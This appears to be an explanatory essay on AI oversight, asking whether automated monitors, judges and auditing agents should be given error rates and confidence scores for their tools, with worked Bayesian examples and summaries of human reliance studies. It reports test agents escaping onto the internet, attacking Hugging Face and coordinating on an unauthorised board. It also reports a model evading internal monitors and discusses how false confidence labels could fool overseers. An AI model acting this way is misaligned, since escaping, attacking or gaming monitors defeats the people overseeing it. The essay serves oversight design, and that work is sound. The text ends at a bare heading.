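# Should automated overseers be told how reliable their tools and explanations are?

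## What are automated overseers, and what could they be told about their tools?

An automated overseer is an AI system that judges the behaviour of another AI system. Developers use overseers because AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by themselves, searching the web and running programs) produce far more text than people can read. Besides the raw text, an overseer often has other tools, such as detectors, search engines, summaries written by other models, and explanations of why a model acted as it did. Some of what these tools return is wrong, and developers have to decide whether, when and how precisely to tell the overseer about these errors.

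In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, which *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates were roughly as long as 10,000 novels. So they used AI models to do much of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000. The investigators warned that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes this warning before reporting its own tests of AI reviewers of agent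 transcripts.

### Monitors, judges and auditing agents

A monitor reads another system's actions or outputs and flags the suspicious ones. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call monitors the main form of oversight for the agents that developers run inside their own companies.

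*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Small detectors check every token (a word or piece of a word) that the watched model produces. They pass anything worrying to slower AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes and estimates that the monitor uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it watches. By October, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) listed five steps: probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. In such a system each stage is a tool for the next, so the question of what to tell an overseer about its tools arises whenever one stage passes a case to another.

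A judge grades or labels finished work, often in experiments too large for people to mark by hand. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, used Qwen3.5-27B to decide whether 14 other models had carried planted falsehoods from web searches into their answers. On 200 cases that people also labelled, the judge agreed with the human majority 98.5% of the time. That figure helps human readers decide how far to trust an overseer. The dispute is over whether to give overseers similar figures about their own tools.

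An auditing agent investigates a model over many steps, using tools to find hidden or unwanted behaviour. Anthropic built several in 2025. One chats with the model under investigation, analyses data and inspects the model's internal workings. Another holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and Anthropic used it to look for worrying behaviour in its Claude 4 models. The three kinds of overseer overlap. The investigative stages of OpenAI's monitor resemble auditing agents, and what Hall and Thompson call "AI auditors" are judges as defined here, because they label transcripts of finished work.

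### The tools

The simplest tool is a classifier, a program that assigns a label or a score to a piece of text. A probe is a classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, instead of the words. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Their preferred probe takes the activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, averages them over the conversation with learned weights, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The monitored model already computes those activations, so the probe uses about a million times less computation than having a second language model read the conversation.

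Classifiers and probes normally produce a score, but most other tools don't. A web search returns pages, a search through a model's training data returns documents, and a code executor returns what the program printed. A wrong result from these tools can look much like a right one.

Reports from other models have the same defect, and one model can compound another's errors. Albergotti retells a case from the Hugging Face investigation in which one analysis agent did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", but this board was the attacking agents' own unauthorised message board.

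Overseers also read written explanations of a model's behaviour, which may be false even when they are fluent. Some come from the watched model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read this reasoning do better than monitors that see only actions. Leading models are still not perfectly monitorable, meaning that people cannot always tell what they are doing from their actions, outputs and other evidence. Other explanations come from interpretability tools, some of which describe in words what a part of the network responds to.

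### What reliability information looks like

Reliability information, or reliability metadata, is anything attached to a tool's output that indicates how far to trust it. It comes in four main kinds, each shown here with a line a developer might put in an overseer's prompt. The first line uses real results from McKenzie and colleagues' best probe, and the others are invented.

- An error rate describes how often a tool is wrong across many cases: "This probe flags 43% of high-stakes conversations and 1% of ordinary ones."
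- A per-output confidence gives the chance that one particular output is correct: "Search summary 3. Estimated probability that it is correct: 0.72."
- An explanation quality score rates how faithful, specific or useful an explanation is: "Explanation of feature 1402. Faithfulness 2 out of 5, specificity 4 out of 5."
- A note on source or tested range records where an output came from, or the conditions under which anyone has tested the tool: "Tested on transcripts from GPT-5.6 Sol. Not tested on GPT-6 Astra."

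The error rate in the first line has two parts because accuracy alone can mislead. If 5 transcripts in 100 contain sabotage, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time but useless. Its true positive rate (the share of bad cases that a tool flags) shows the problem, because it is zero. Similarly, a detector that flags everything has a false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a tool flags by mistake) of 100%.

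Both rates depend on the threshold for an alarm and on what the tool is looking for, so an overseer told only that a tool is "80% accurate" learns little. McKenzie and colleagues' probe catches 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false alarm rate of 1%, and considerably more at 20% to 40%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest models that Hall and Thompson tested caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) but only about 80% of sandbagging (hiding one's abilities).

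The overseer also needs the base rate, which is how common the thing it is looking for is before any tool has returned a result. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the conversations were high-stakes, but the share in ordinary traffic is presumably far lower. If so, a smaller fraction of alarms will be genuine in ordinary traffic, even if the two rates stay the same.

Per-output confidence poses a different problem, because it is hard to find a trustworthy source for the number. *Proxy Confidence* (2026), a study of ordinary agents, reviews the options. Developers can ask a model to state its confidence, but the stated figure is least reliable when the model is confidently wrong. They can also run the model several times and measure how well the answers agree, but if an agent gives almost the same answer on every run, a repeated mistake looks like certainty. The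 study proposes having a second model score each tool call without access to the first model's internals.

Notes on the range over which a tool was tested matter because the monitored systems keep changing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A monitor's true positive rate measured on Sol may well overstate its rate on Astra. For many techniques, there is not yet much to put in such a note. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute describes their efficacy and limits as "poorly understood".

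### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. Among outputs with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be correct, or in symbols

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p.$$

Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a score that ranks every correct output above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.

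If 80 of 100 search summaries are right, a scoring method that gives every summary 0.80 is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, because the scores don't distinguish the 20 wrong summaries from the right ones. Another method that gives the right summaries 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.95 has an AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated because none of the summaries it scores at 0.95 is correct.

An overseer that took the second method's scores at face value would accept all 100 summaries, but a short program that discarded everything below 0.97 would remove exactly the bad ones. Anyone with enough labelled examples could also work out how often summaries scored 0.95 are actually good, and correct the scores. Relabelling the first method's scores can't show which summaries to doubt, because the method only repeats the overall error rate for each one.

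The same split occurs in practice. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but they found its calibration imperfect. So to find the conversations the probe was least certain about, they chose those with scores closest to the median rather than to 0.5.

### Trusting too much and too little

Overreliance is accepting a tool's wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring its right ones. Counting how often a model repeats a tool's errors doesn't show whether it relies on the tool too much, because a tool is meant to supply what the model doesn't know. Yang and colleagues therefore used two measures, though they tested ordinary agents, not overseers. The adoption rate is how often an agent carries a planted falsehood into its final answer. The override rate is the same rate on only the questions that the agent answers correctly without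 the tool. For example, all 14 of their models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading doctored search results.

Both faults can occur in a single judgement. The second analysis agent in the Hugging Face case gave too much weight to the attackers' account of what they had permission to do, and too little to the first agent's concern.

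Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists have studied it in people, and it is one possible cause of overreliance. Another is lack of knowledge, since an overseer may check carefully and still not know enough to spot the error.

### Whether to tell the overseer

The most direct policy is to put the reliability information in the overseer's prompt, next to the output it describes. The argument for this is that the overseer knows things about the case that no fixed rule takes into account. For example, an auditing agent told that an explanation has a low faithfulness score can test the explanation or look for a second source before relying on it.

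An alternative is to keep the information out of the prompt and use it in code that weights or filters the tool outputs. Code does the arithmetic the same way every time, whereas a language model might overlook a number or defer to it too much. In McKenzie and colleagues' two-stage monitor, for example, a probe scores every conversation. A program sends the uncertain ones to a language model for a second score, without asking it to assess the probe, and averages the two scores. *Proxy Confidence* presents both policies using a single score. In one mode, high-confidence actions go ahead and low-confidence ones go to a person. In the other, the agent receives the score with the tool's result and chooses its next move.

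The remaining policy is to tell the overseer how reliable the tool is only after it has examined the evidence and committed to a view. This keeps the first view independent, so a disagreement between overseer and tool carries some information. However, it adds a step, and the overseer may be slow to change its view once committed. A developer can also combine policies, for example by filtering out the worst outputs in code and labelling the rest.

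Telling an overseer how reliable its tools are can fail in two ways. The information may be wrong, as when a true positive rate comes from tests on an older model. Or the information may be right, but the overseer may ignore or misuse it. Yang and colleagues found agents that questioned a tool's false result in their written reasoning, and sometimes even wrote the correct answer there, but still gave the user the false result. An overseer could disregard a warning label in the same way. Using the information in code avoids this second problem but doesn't correct information that is wrong.

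Someone may also manipulate the information. Yang and colleagues suggest that tool providers could attach reliability labels to their own outputs, but providers may want their tools to be rated well. In oversight, the monitored system may also benefit from a false label. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers instructed it to evade monitoring, could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors. A model that could also raise the confidence score on misleading evidence would have another way to evade oversight, and an overseer that paid close attention to such scores would be easier to fool.

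## What would a perfectly rational overseer do with a tool's error rate?

To judge how well an overseer uses a tool's error rate, we need to know how much it could gain by using it perfectly. Decision theorists work this out with an imaginary agent that knows the base rate and the tool's error rates, makes no arithmetic mistakes, and always picks the action with the best expected result. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls this agent's expected performance the rational agent benchmark. No real agent with the same signals can do better on average. The baseline is the same agent's expected performance without the signals, and the value of information is the benchmark minus the baseline.

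*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies this benchmark to people who receive advice from an AI system. It defines the right amount of reliance as how often the ideal agent would side with the AI when the person and the AI disagree. A single mistake therefore doesn't prove that someone relied too much on a tool, because following the tool may have been the better choice at the time.

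### What a flag means

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts of AI agents at work, and 1% of them contain sabotage. The monitor has a detector that flags 90% of transcripts with sabotage and 5% of harmless ones. The detector will flag 90 of the 100 transcripts with sabotage, but also 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged transcripts contain sabotage, so a flagged transcript has a 15.4% chance of containing sabotage.

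Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. It is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a flag, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.90/0.05 = 18. The flag turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 18 to 99, which is a probability of 18/(18 + 99), or 15.4%.

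Alan Turing used this form of the rule for wartime codebreaking. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), made public decades after his death, he calls it the factor principle and illustrates it with invented figures. One man in five dies of heart failure, and two-thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die of other causes. The "factor" is the ratio of those two proportions, 8/3. Learning that a man died in bed therefore raises the odds of heart failure from 1:4 to 2:3, a 40% chance.

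The absence of a flag is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, so an unflagged transcript has a 0.1% chance of being bad.

A likelihood ratio stays the same across settings if the true and false positive rates do, but the 15.4% also changes with the base rate. At the threshold where McKenzie and colleagues' probe has a true positive rate of 43% and a false positive rate of 1%, its likelihood ratio is 43. About 98% of its alarms would be genuine on their balanced test sets, but only 30% would be if 1% of conversations were high-stakes.

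When bad cases are rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the true positive rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Lowering the true positive rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. Raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even if the detector catches all 20. Axelsson expected a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms.

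### Why "95% accurate" is not enough

The detector in the worked example classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 transcripts correctly, so its developer could truthfully call it 95% accurate. But because only 1% of the transcripts are bad, a detector that never flags anything would be 99% accurate.

Measuring accuracy on a balanced test set, half bad and half harmless, rules out the useless detector but doesn't distinguish between the three detectors in this table, which would all score 95%.

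| True positive rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance that a flagged transcript is bad, at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | unlimited | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 16.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 9.2% |

### When the error rate changes the decision

Whether the monitor should send a transcript with a 15.4% chance of being bad to a person for review depends on how much worse it is to miss a bad transcript than to review one. Suppose a review always uncovers the truth and counts as a loss of 1 unit, while missing a bad transcript counts as a loss of *C* units. If *p* is the chance that the transcript is bad, the expected loss from skipping review is *p* × *C*, so the monitor should send the transcript for review when *p* is greater than 1/*C*. If *C* is 5, the threshold is 20% and the monitor should let a flagged transcript go, but if *C* is 50, the threshold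 is 2% and the monitor should send it for review.

The total costs over 10,000 transcripts are as follows.

| Policy | Missed case costs 5 | Missed case costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 500 | 5,000 |
| Review every flagged transcript | 635 | 1,085 |

Now suppose the monitor doesn't know the false positive rate and considers 1% and 5% equally likely. For a single transcript, this is equivalent to a rate of 3%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 30 and the flagged transcript has a 23.3% chance of being bad. If a missed case costs 5, that chance is just above the threshold, so the monitor sends flagged transcripts to review. If it is told that the true rate is 5%, the chance falls to 15.4% and it stops sending them, which saves 135 units over the 10,000 transcripts. If a missed case costs 50, the monitor should review flagged transcripts at either rate, so telling it the rate saves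 nothing.

(A monitor that remembered earlier cases could estimate the rate for itself. The detector would flag nearly 6% of all transcripts at the higher rate and less than 2% at the lower one. A monitor that starts afresh with each transcript can't do this.)

So a tool can be useful when knowing its error rate is not, and the reverse. If a missed case is a loss of 5 units, the detector is useless on its own, and the error rate is worth knowing because it lets the overseer see this. If the loss is 50 units, the detector reduces losses by 3,915 units and knowing the error rate adds nothing. When adding reliability information to an overseer's prompt doesn't improve its decisions, the overseer may have ignored the information, or the information may have been no reason to change any decision in that task.

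Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for the probability of disease from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of treatment. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower cut-off, and should treat without testing above the upper one. For the detector in the example, if a missed case counts as a loss of 5, the cut-offs are base rates of about 1.4% and 70%. Even flagged transcripts aren't worth reviewing below the first, and all transcripts are worth reviewing above the second, flagged or not. An overseer therefore needs the base rate and the loss from a missed case to make use of the error rates, and has to guess both if the developer supplies only the error rates.

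### Wrong and outdated figures

Even an ideal overseer can make bad decisions if it receives wrong figures. If its developer states the false positive rate as 1% when it is really 5%, the overseer will calculate a likelihood ratio of 90 and put the chance that a flagged transcript is bad at 47.6% instead of the correct 15.4%. If each missed case loses 5 units, it will send all 585 flagged transcripts to review and waste 135 units. It does no better than the monitor that didn't know the rate, even though it calculates correctly.

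An error in the other direction can cause a larger loss. If the real rate is 1% and the developer states it as 5%, perhaps because someone has improved the detector since the last test, the overseer will ignore flags it should act on. Its total loss will be 500 units instead of 239.

Overstating the true positive rate leads to mistakes on the transcripts that the detector doesn't flag. Suppose that the detector's true positive rate has fallen from 90% to 60%, as might happen when a newer model writes less incriminating reasoning. The chance that a flagged transcript is bad falls only from 15.4% to 10.8%, but the chance that an unflagged one is bad quadruples, from 0.1% to 0.4%. If missing a bad transcript is 500 times as bad as reviewing one, the overseer should review any transcript with more than a 0.2% chance of being bad. An overseer that still assumes 90% will therefore clear more than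 9,000 transcripts that it should have reviewed.

### Two flags are not always twice the evidence

Suppose a second detector, with the same error rates as the first, also flags the transcript. If the two detectors are independent, the overseer can multiply the odds by 18 again. The odds rise to 324 to 99, a 76.6% chance that the transcript is bad. Independence here means that, among harmless transcripts, the second detector is just as likely to flag one whether or not the first flagged it, and that the same is true among bad transcripts.

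If the second detector simply repeats the first one's results, errors included, its flag adds nothing, and the chance stays at 15.4%. In general the overseer has to multiply by

$$\frac{P(\text{second flag} \mid \text{bad, first flag})}{P(\text{second flag} \mid \text{harmless, first flag})}$$

Many real pairs of tools will fall between the two extremes. For example, if the second detector flags half of the first one's false alarms and 90% of its correct detections, the ratio is 1.8 and the chance rises to 24.7%. Each detector's own error rates are the same in all three cases, so the overseer also needs to know how often the tools make the same mistakes.

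Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that are accurate, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The task was ordinary sentence labelling, not oversight of another AI system. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and people disagree about them too, but shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's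 shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% on a finer measure.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested something closer to oversight. Their judges had to pick the better of two responses to a prompt, a task that developers use to produce training data. A standard formula converts *n* judges, whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

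$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each more than 90% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula, these three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

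Different companies built those three models, so buying tools from several suppliers doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Hossain and colleagues found that strong judges from different companies were about as correlated with one another as Google's Gemini models were. Adding weaker open-weight judges brought more independent errors but lowered the accuracy of the panel's majority vote from 93.3%, with the three strong judges alone, to 91.5%. The effective number of judges measures how much of the evidence is redundant, and is a poor guide to how accurate the panel will be.

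An overseer that multiplies likelihood ratios without allowing for shared errors counts the same evidence twice. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found in experiments that many people also double-count when their sources overlap, so their beliefs move too far when a story is repeated. In the worked example, an overseer that mistook two copies of one detector for independent tools would put the chance that a flagged transcript is bad at 76.6% and send every flagged transcript to review. A person who checked the error rates in its prompt would find nothing wrong with them.

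### Whether more information can hurt

For an ideal agent deciding alone, extra information can't make decisions worse on average. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell counts source A as more informative than source B if, in every decision problem, someone with A can match any expected losses achievable with B. He proved that this holds whenever one could imitate B by adding random noise to A's results or discarding part of them. A flag with an error rate therefore counts as more informative than a bare flag, because deleting the error rate leaves the bare flag.

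The reason is that the agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. If *s* is the message it receives, *a* an action and *u* the value of the result, then

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a E[u(a) \mid s] \;\geq\; \max_a E[u(a)]$$

The agent can choose the best action for each message on the left, but must choose one action for all of them on the right. The philosopher I. J. Good gave the best-known version of this argument in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

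Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank every pair of tools, though. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that for questions with two possible answers, such as bad or harmless, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. An overseer might choose between the detector in the example and a tool with the rates of McKenzie and colleagues' probe, 43% and 1%. If each missed case is a loss of 5 units, the probe is better, with a total loss of 427 units against the detector's 500. If each missed case is a loss of 50, the detector is much better, at 1,085 against 2,992. A single reliability score for each tool would have to rank one above the other, and that ranking would be wrong for some overseers.

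The guarantee also requires the overseer to process the information correctly and to know how its sources depend on one another. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who receives AI advice. The benefit is the value an ideal agent would get from the advice minus a penalty for misusing it, so the person does worse with the advice whenever the penalty exceeds that value. In this model, if the person treats the advice as independent of what they already know, it always helps when less than half of the AI's evidence is already familiar to them, but advice from a weak AI does harm when more than half is.

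This is mathematics about an imagined person, not an experiment on overseers, but an auditing agent could get into the same position. An agent that reads a transcript and then another model's summary of it has already seen most of the summary's evidence. Experiments are needed to show whether language models combine probabilities correctly, even when they have exact figures.

Another difficulty is that a developer may know only that a tool's false positive rate is between 1% and 5%, with no idea which values are more likely. In the worked example, a flag then means that the chance of badness is between 15.4% and 47.6%, a range that includes the 20% threshold. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs like these, at least under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

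Even a perfectly rational overseer may make worse final decisions if checking has a cost. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which a patient may have a severe condition that treatment helps a lot, a mild one that it helps a little, or one that it makes worse. Without AI advice, the doctor pays for further tests before deciding. With AI advice that identifies the severe cases perfectly, the doctor treats those patients and stops testing the others, because the tests no longer seem worth their cost. The doctor is better off overall once the savings on tests are counted, but the quality of the treatment decisions falls by 17.6% because patients with the mild condition now go untreated.

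Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possibilities, so a monitor that only has to separate bad transcripts from harmless ones is safe from it. It can still happen to an auditing agent that has to work out which of several problems a model has. If a developer rewards such an agent for saving computing power, a reassuring confidence score might lead it to skip checks that the developer would have wanted, even though skipping them is rational by the standard it was trained on.

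Good's argument also assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't change the facts the decision depends on. Schwarz sets out the proof and its assumptions in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, and calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false". A tool supplier can break the assumption about evidence by responding to how an overseer uses the tool's figures. If the overseer skips review whenever a tool reports confidence above 0.9, the supplier has a reason to make the tool report 0.95.

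## What happened when people were told how reliable their decision aids were?

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how people respond when told how reliable a tool is since at least the 1990s, first with alarms and cockpit aids and later with AI predictions. The participants were pilots, doctors, students and online workers, and none of them was overseeing an AI agent. But like an automated overseer, they had to decide whether to follow a tool that is sometimes wrong.

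The field takes much of its vocabulary from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, which called overreliance on automation "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. More trust would have helped the mills but not the ship, so a label that only increases trust in a tool isn't necessarily an improvement. Lee and See's goal is appropriate reliance, meaning that people rely on automation when that is warranted and not otherwise.

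Many of the experiments measure only how often people follow the tool. Fewer measure whether their decisions get better, and the two results often differ.

### Error rates for a whole tool

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested disclosure in 2009 with a simulated combat identification aid. Such an aid sends a signal to a soldier's target and waits for a reply from a friendly transponder. If no reply comes, it reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. The right response to "unknown" therefore depends on how often the aid fails. The researchers told half of their 24 participants how reliable the aid was, and this half adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than the others did.

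Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran a much larger test in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asking 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their date again. For each of 40 dates, a worker made a guess, saw a model's prediction, and could then change the guess. Some workers received no information about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large test set. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models, one with each accuracy, that made identical predictions on these 40 dates.

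Since everyone saw the same predictions, any difference between the groups came from the label. Workers shown a label of 90% or 95% followed the model more often, but a label of 70% had no detectable effect compared with no label. After 20 dates, each worker saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The label then explained 1.4% of the variation in how often workers switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%.

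Workers who had read 95% had good reason to discount the label, because a model that is right 95% of the time has less than a 2% chance of getting 16 or fewer of 20 predictions right. In a second experiment, with 757 workers, when the model scored only 55% on the first half, workers who had read 90% did not then follow it detectably more often than those who had read 60%. When the model scored 100%, the label kept its effect. A third experiment, with 1,042 workers, used labels that were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and these still made a difference after workers had seen the model do badly.

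So people respond to a stated error rate, but less when they have evidence of their own. Yin and colleagues studied trust, however, and their results don't establish that any label led to better predictions. They also found signs that workers compared the model's score with their own before deciding how far to trust it. This is the right comparison, but it requires workers to know their own error rate as well as the tool's.

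People who are told how reliable an AI is can still rely on it too little. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. They answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. Seeing the AI's answer improved their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%. If the AI did as well on these questions as it had before, they would have scored about 76% by copying it every time. The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. For each extra point of confidence in their own first answer, the odds that participants would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI fell by about 42%.

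### Where the tool fails

A single error rate doesn't show that most tools are good at some kinds of case and bad at others. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether telling people where an AI does badly helps them. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, a third of the workers had no help, a third had help from an AI that they believed was 90% accurate, and a third had the same help plus a warning on the kinds of case where the AI did badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

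The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could choose its mistakes in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases in one group it handled badly, and 1 of 5 in another. Its overall accuracy was 73%, but the workers had read that it was 90%.

Workers who had both the AI and the warnings did significantly better than workers without help on two of the three tasks, reviews and birds. They did not do significantly better overall on any task than workers who had the AI without warnings, but with about 25 people in each group, only a large difference would have been significant. On the third task, satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate without help, so they had little room to improve.

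The warnings worked as intended on two kinds of woodpecker. People could tell these apart without help, but workers who had the AI without warnings accepted its mistakes. The warning brought accuracy back up. In the other tasks, the warnings made no significant difference on the cases that carried them. Cabrera and colleagues attribute some of the overall benefit to a side effect of the warnings, because people who saw them on some cases relied more on the AI for the rest.

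The fake-review task shows how much information people can leave unused. A review is either truthful or deceptive, so if the AI is right about only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, anyone who reverses its answer on those reviews will be right 80% of the time. A worker who knew nothing about hotels could have been right on 26 of 30 reviews, or 87%, by doing what the ideal agent described earlier would do: following the AI on ordinary reviews and reversing its answer wherever a warning gave an accuracy below 50%. The workers were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right on 73%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know what to do about it.

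### Confidence in single cases

A pilot in bad weather needs to know whether a decision aid is right at that moment. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with ice building up on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that showed the aircraft's status, and nine had a display that gave commands. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave commands.

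McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, then tested a remedy. They had 30 flying instructors fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect icing. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw its confidence, which was updated continually. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

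This is the best evidence that confidence scores can improve people's actions as well as their beliefs. But it comes from experts who could see within moments how their actions affected the aircraft and adjust, and few overseers get feedback that quickly.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores made people's trust more accurate but did not make their decisions more accurate. The study asked 72 online workers to guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, each worker made 40 guesses and chose each time whether to keep their own or use the model's. Half saw a confidence score worded as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people. The scores were well calibrated.

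Workers who saw the model's confidence scores used its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, workers relied on it about equally at every confidence level. The scores therefore made workers' trust depend more on the model's actual reliability, but their final guesses were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that the same cases were hard for people and the model. People mostly agreed already with the model's high-confidence predictions, so there were few bad guesses to correct, and they were unsure themselves when its confidence was low. The workers were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, with 65% right overall against 75%. A typical worker would therefore have done best by always following the model, so even an ideal agent in that position would have gained nothing from the confidence score. The researchers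 tried to give some workers an advantage by pairing them with a model that couldn't see marital status, the most important attribute. But that model was still 83% accurate on test data, compared with 84% for the full model, so the advantage was small.

The result may be different when people have knowledge that the tool lacks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study in which adding confidence scores to AI assistance made diagnoses more accurate. One possible explanation is that doctors have training that online workers guessing incomes don't have.

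*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews evidence that hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's advice, without making them more accurate. They may have discounted every answer a little instead of learning which ones to doubt. The review also concludes that feedback on an AI's performance can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate.

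Part of the problem may be how people read probabilities. According to prospect theory, a standard account of how people make risky choices, they treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made better decisions when a calibrated model's scores were adjusted for this. The most useful number to show a person may therefore be slightly wrong, which is awkward for a developer who also wants to use the score in code, where the true number is better.

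### Answering only a share of the alarms

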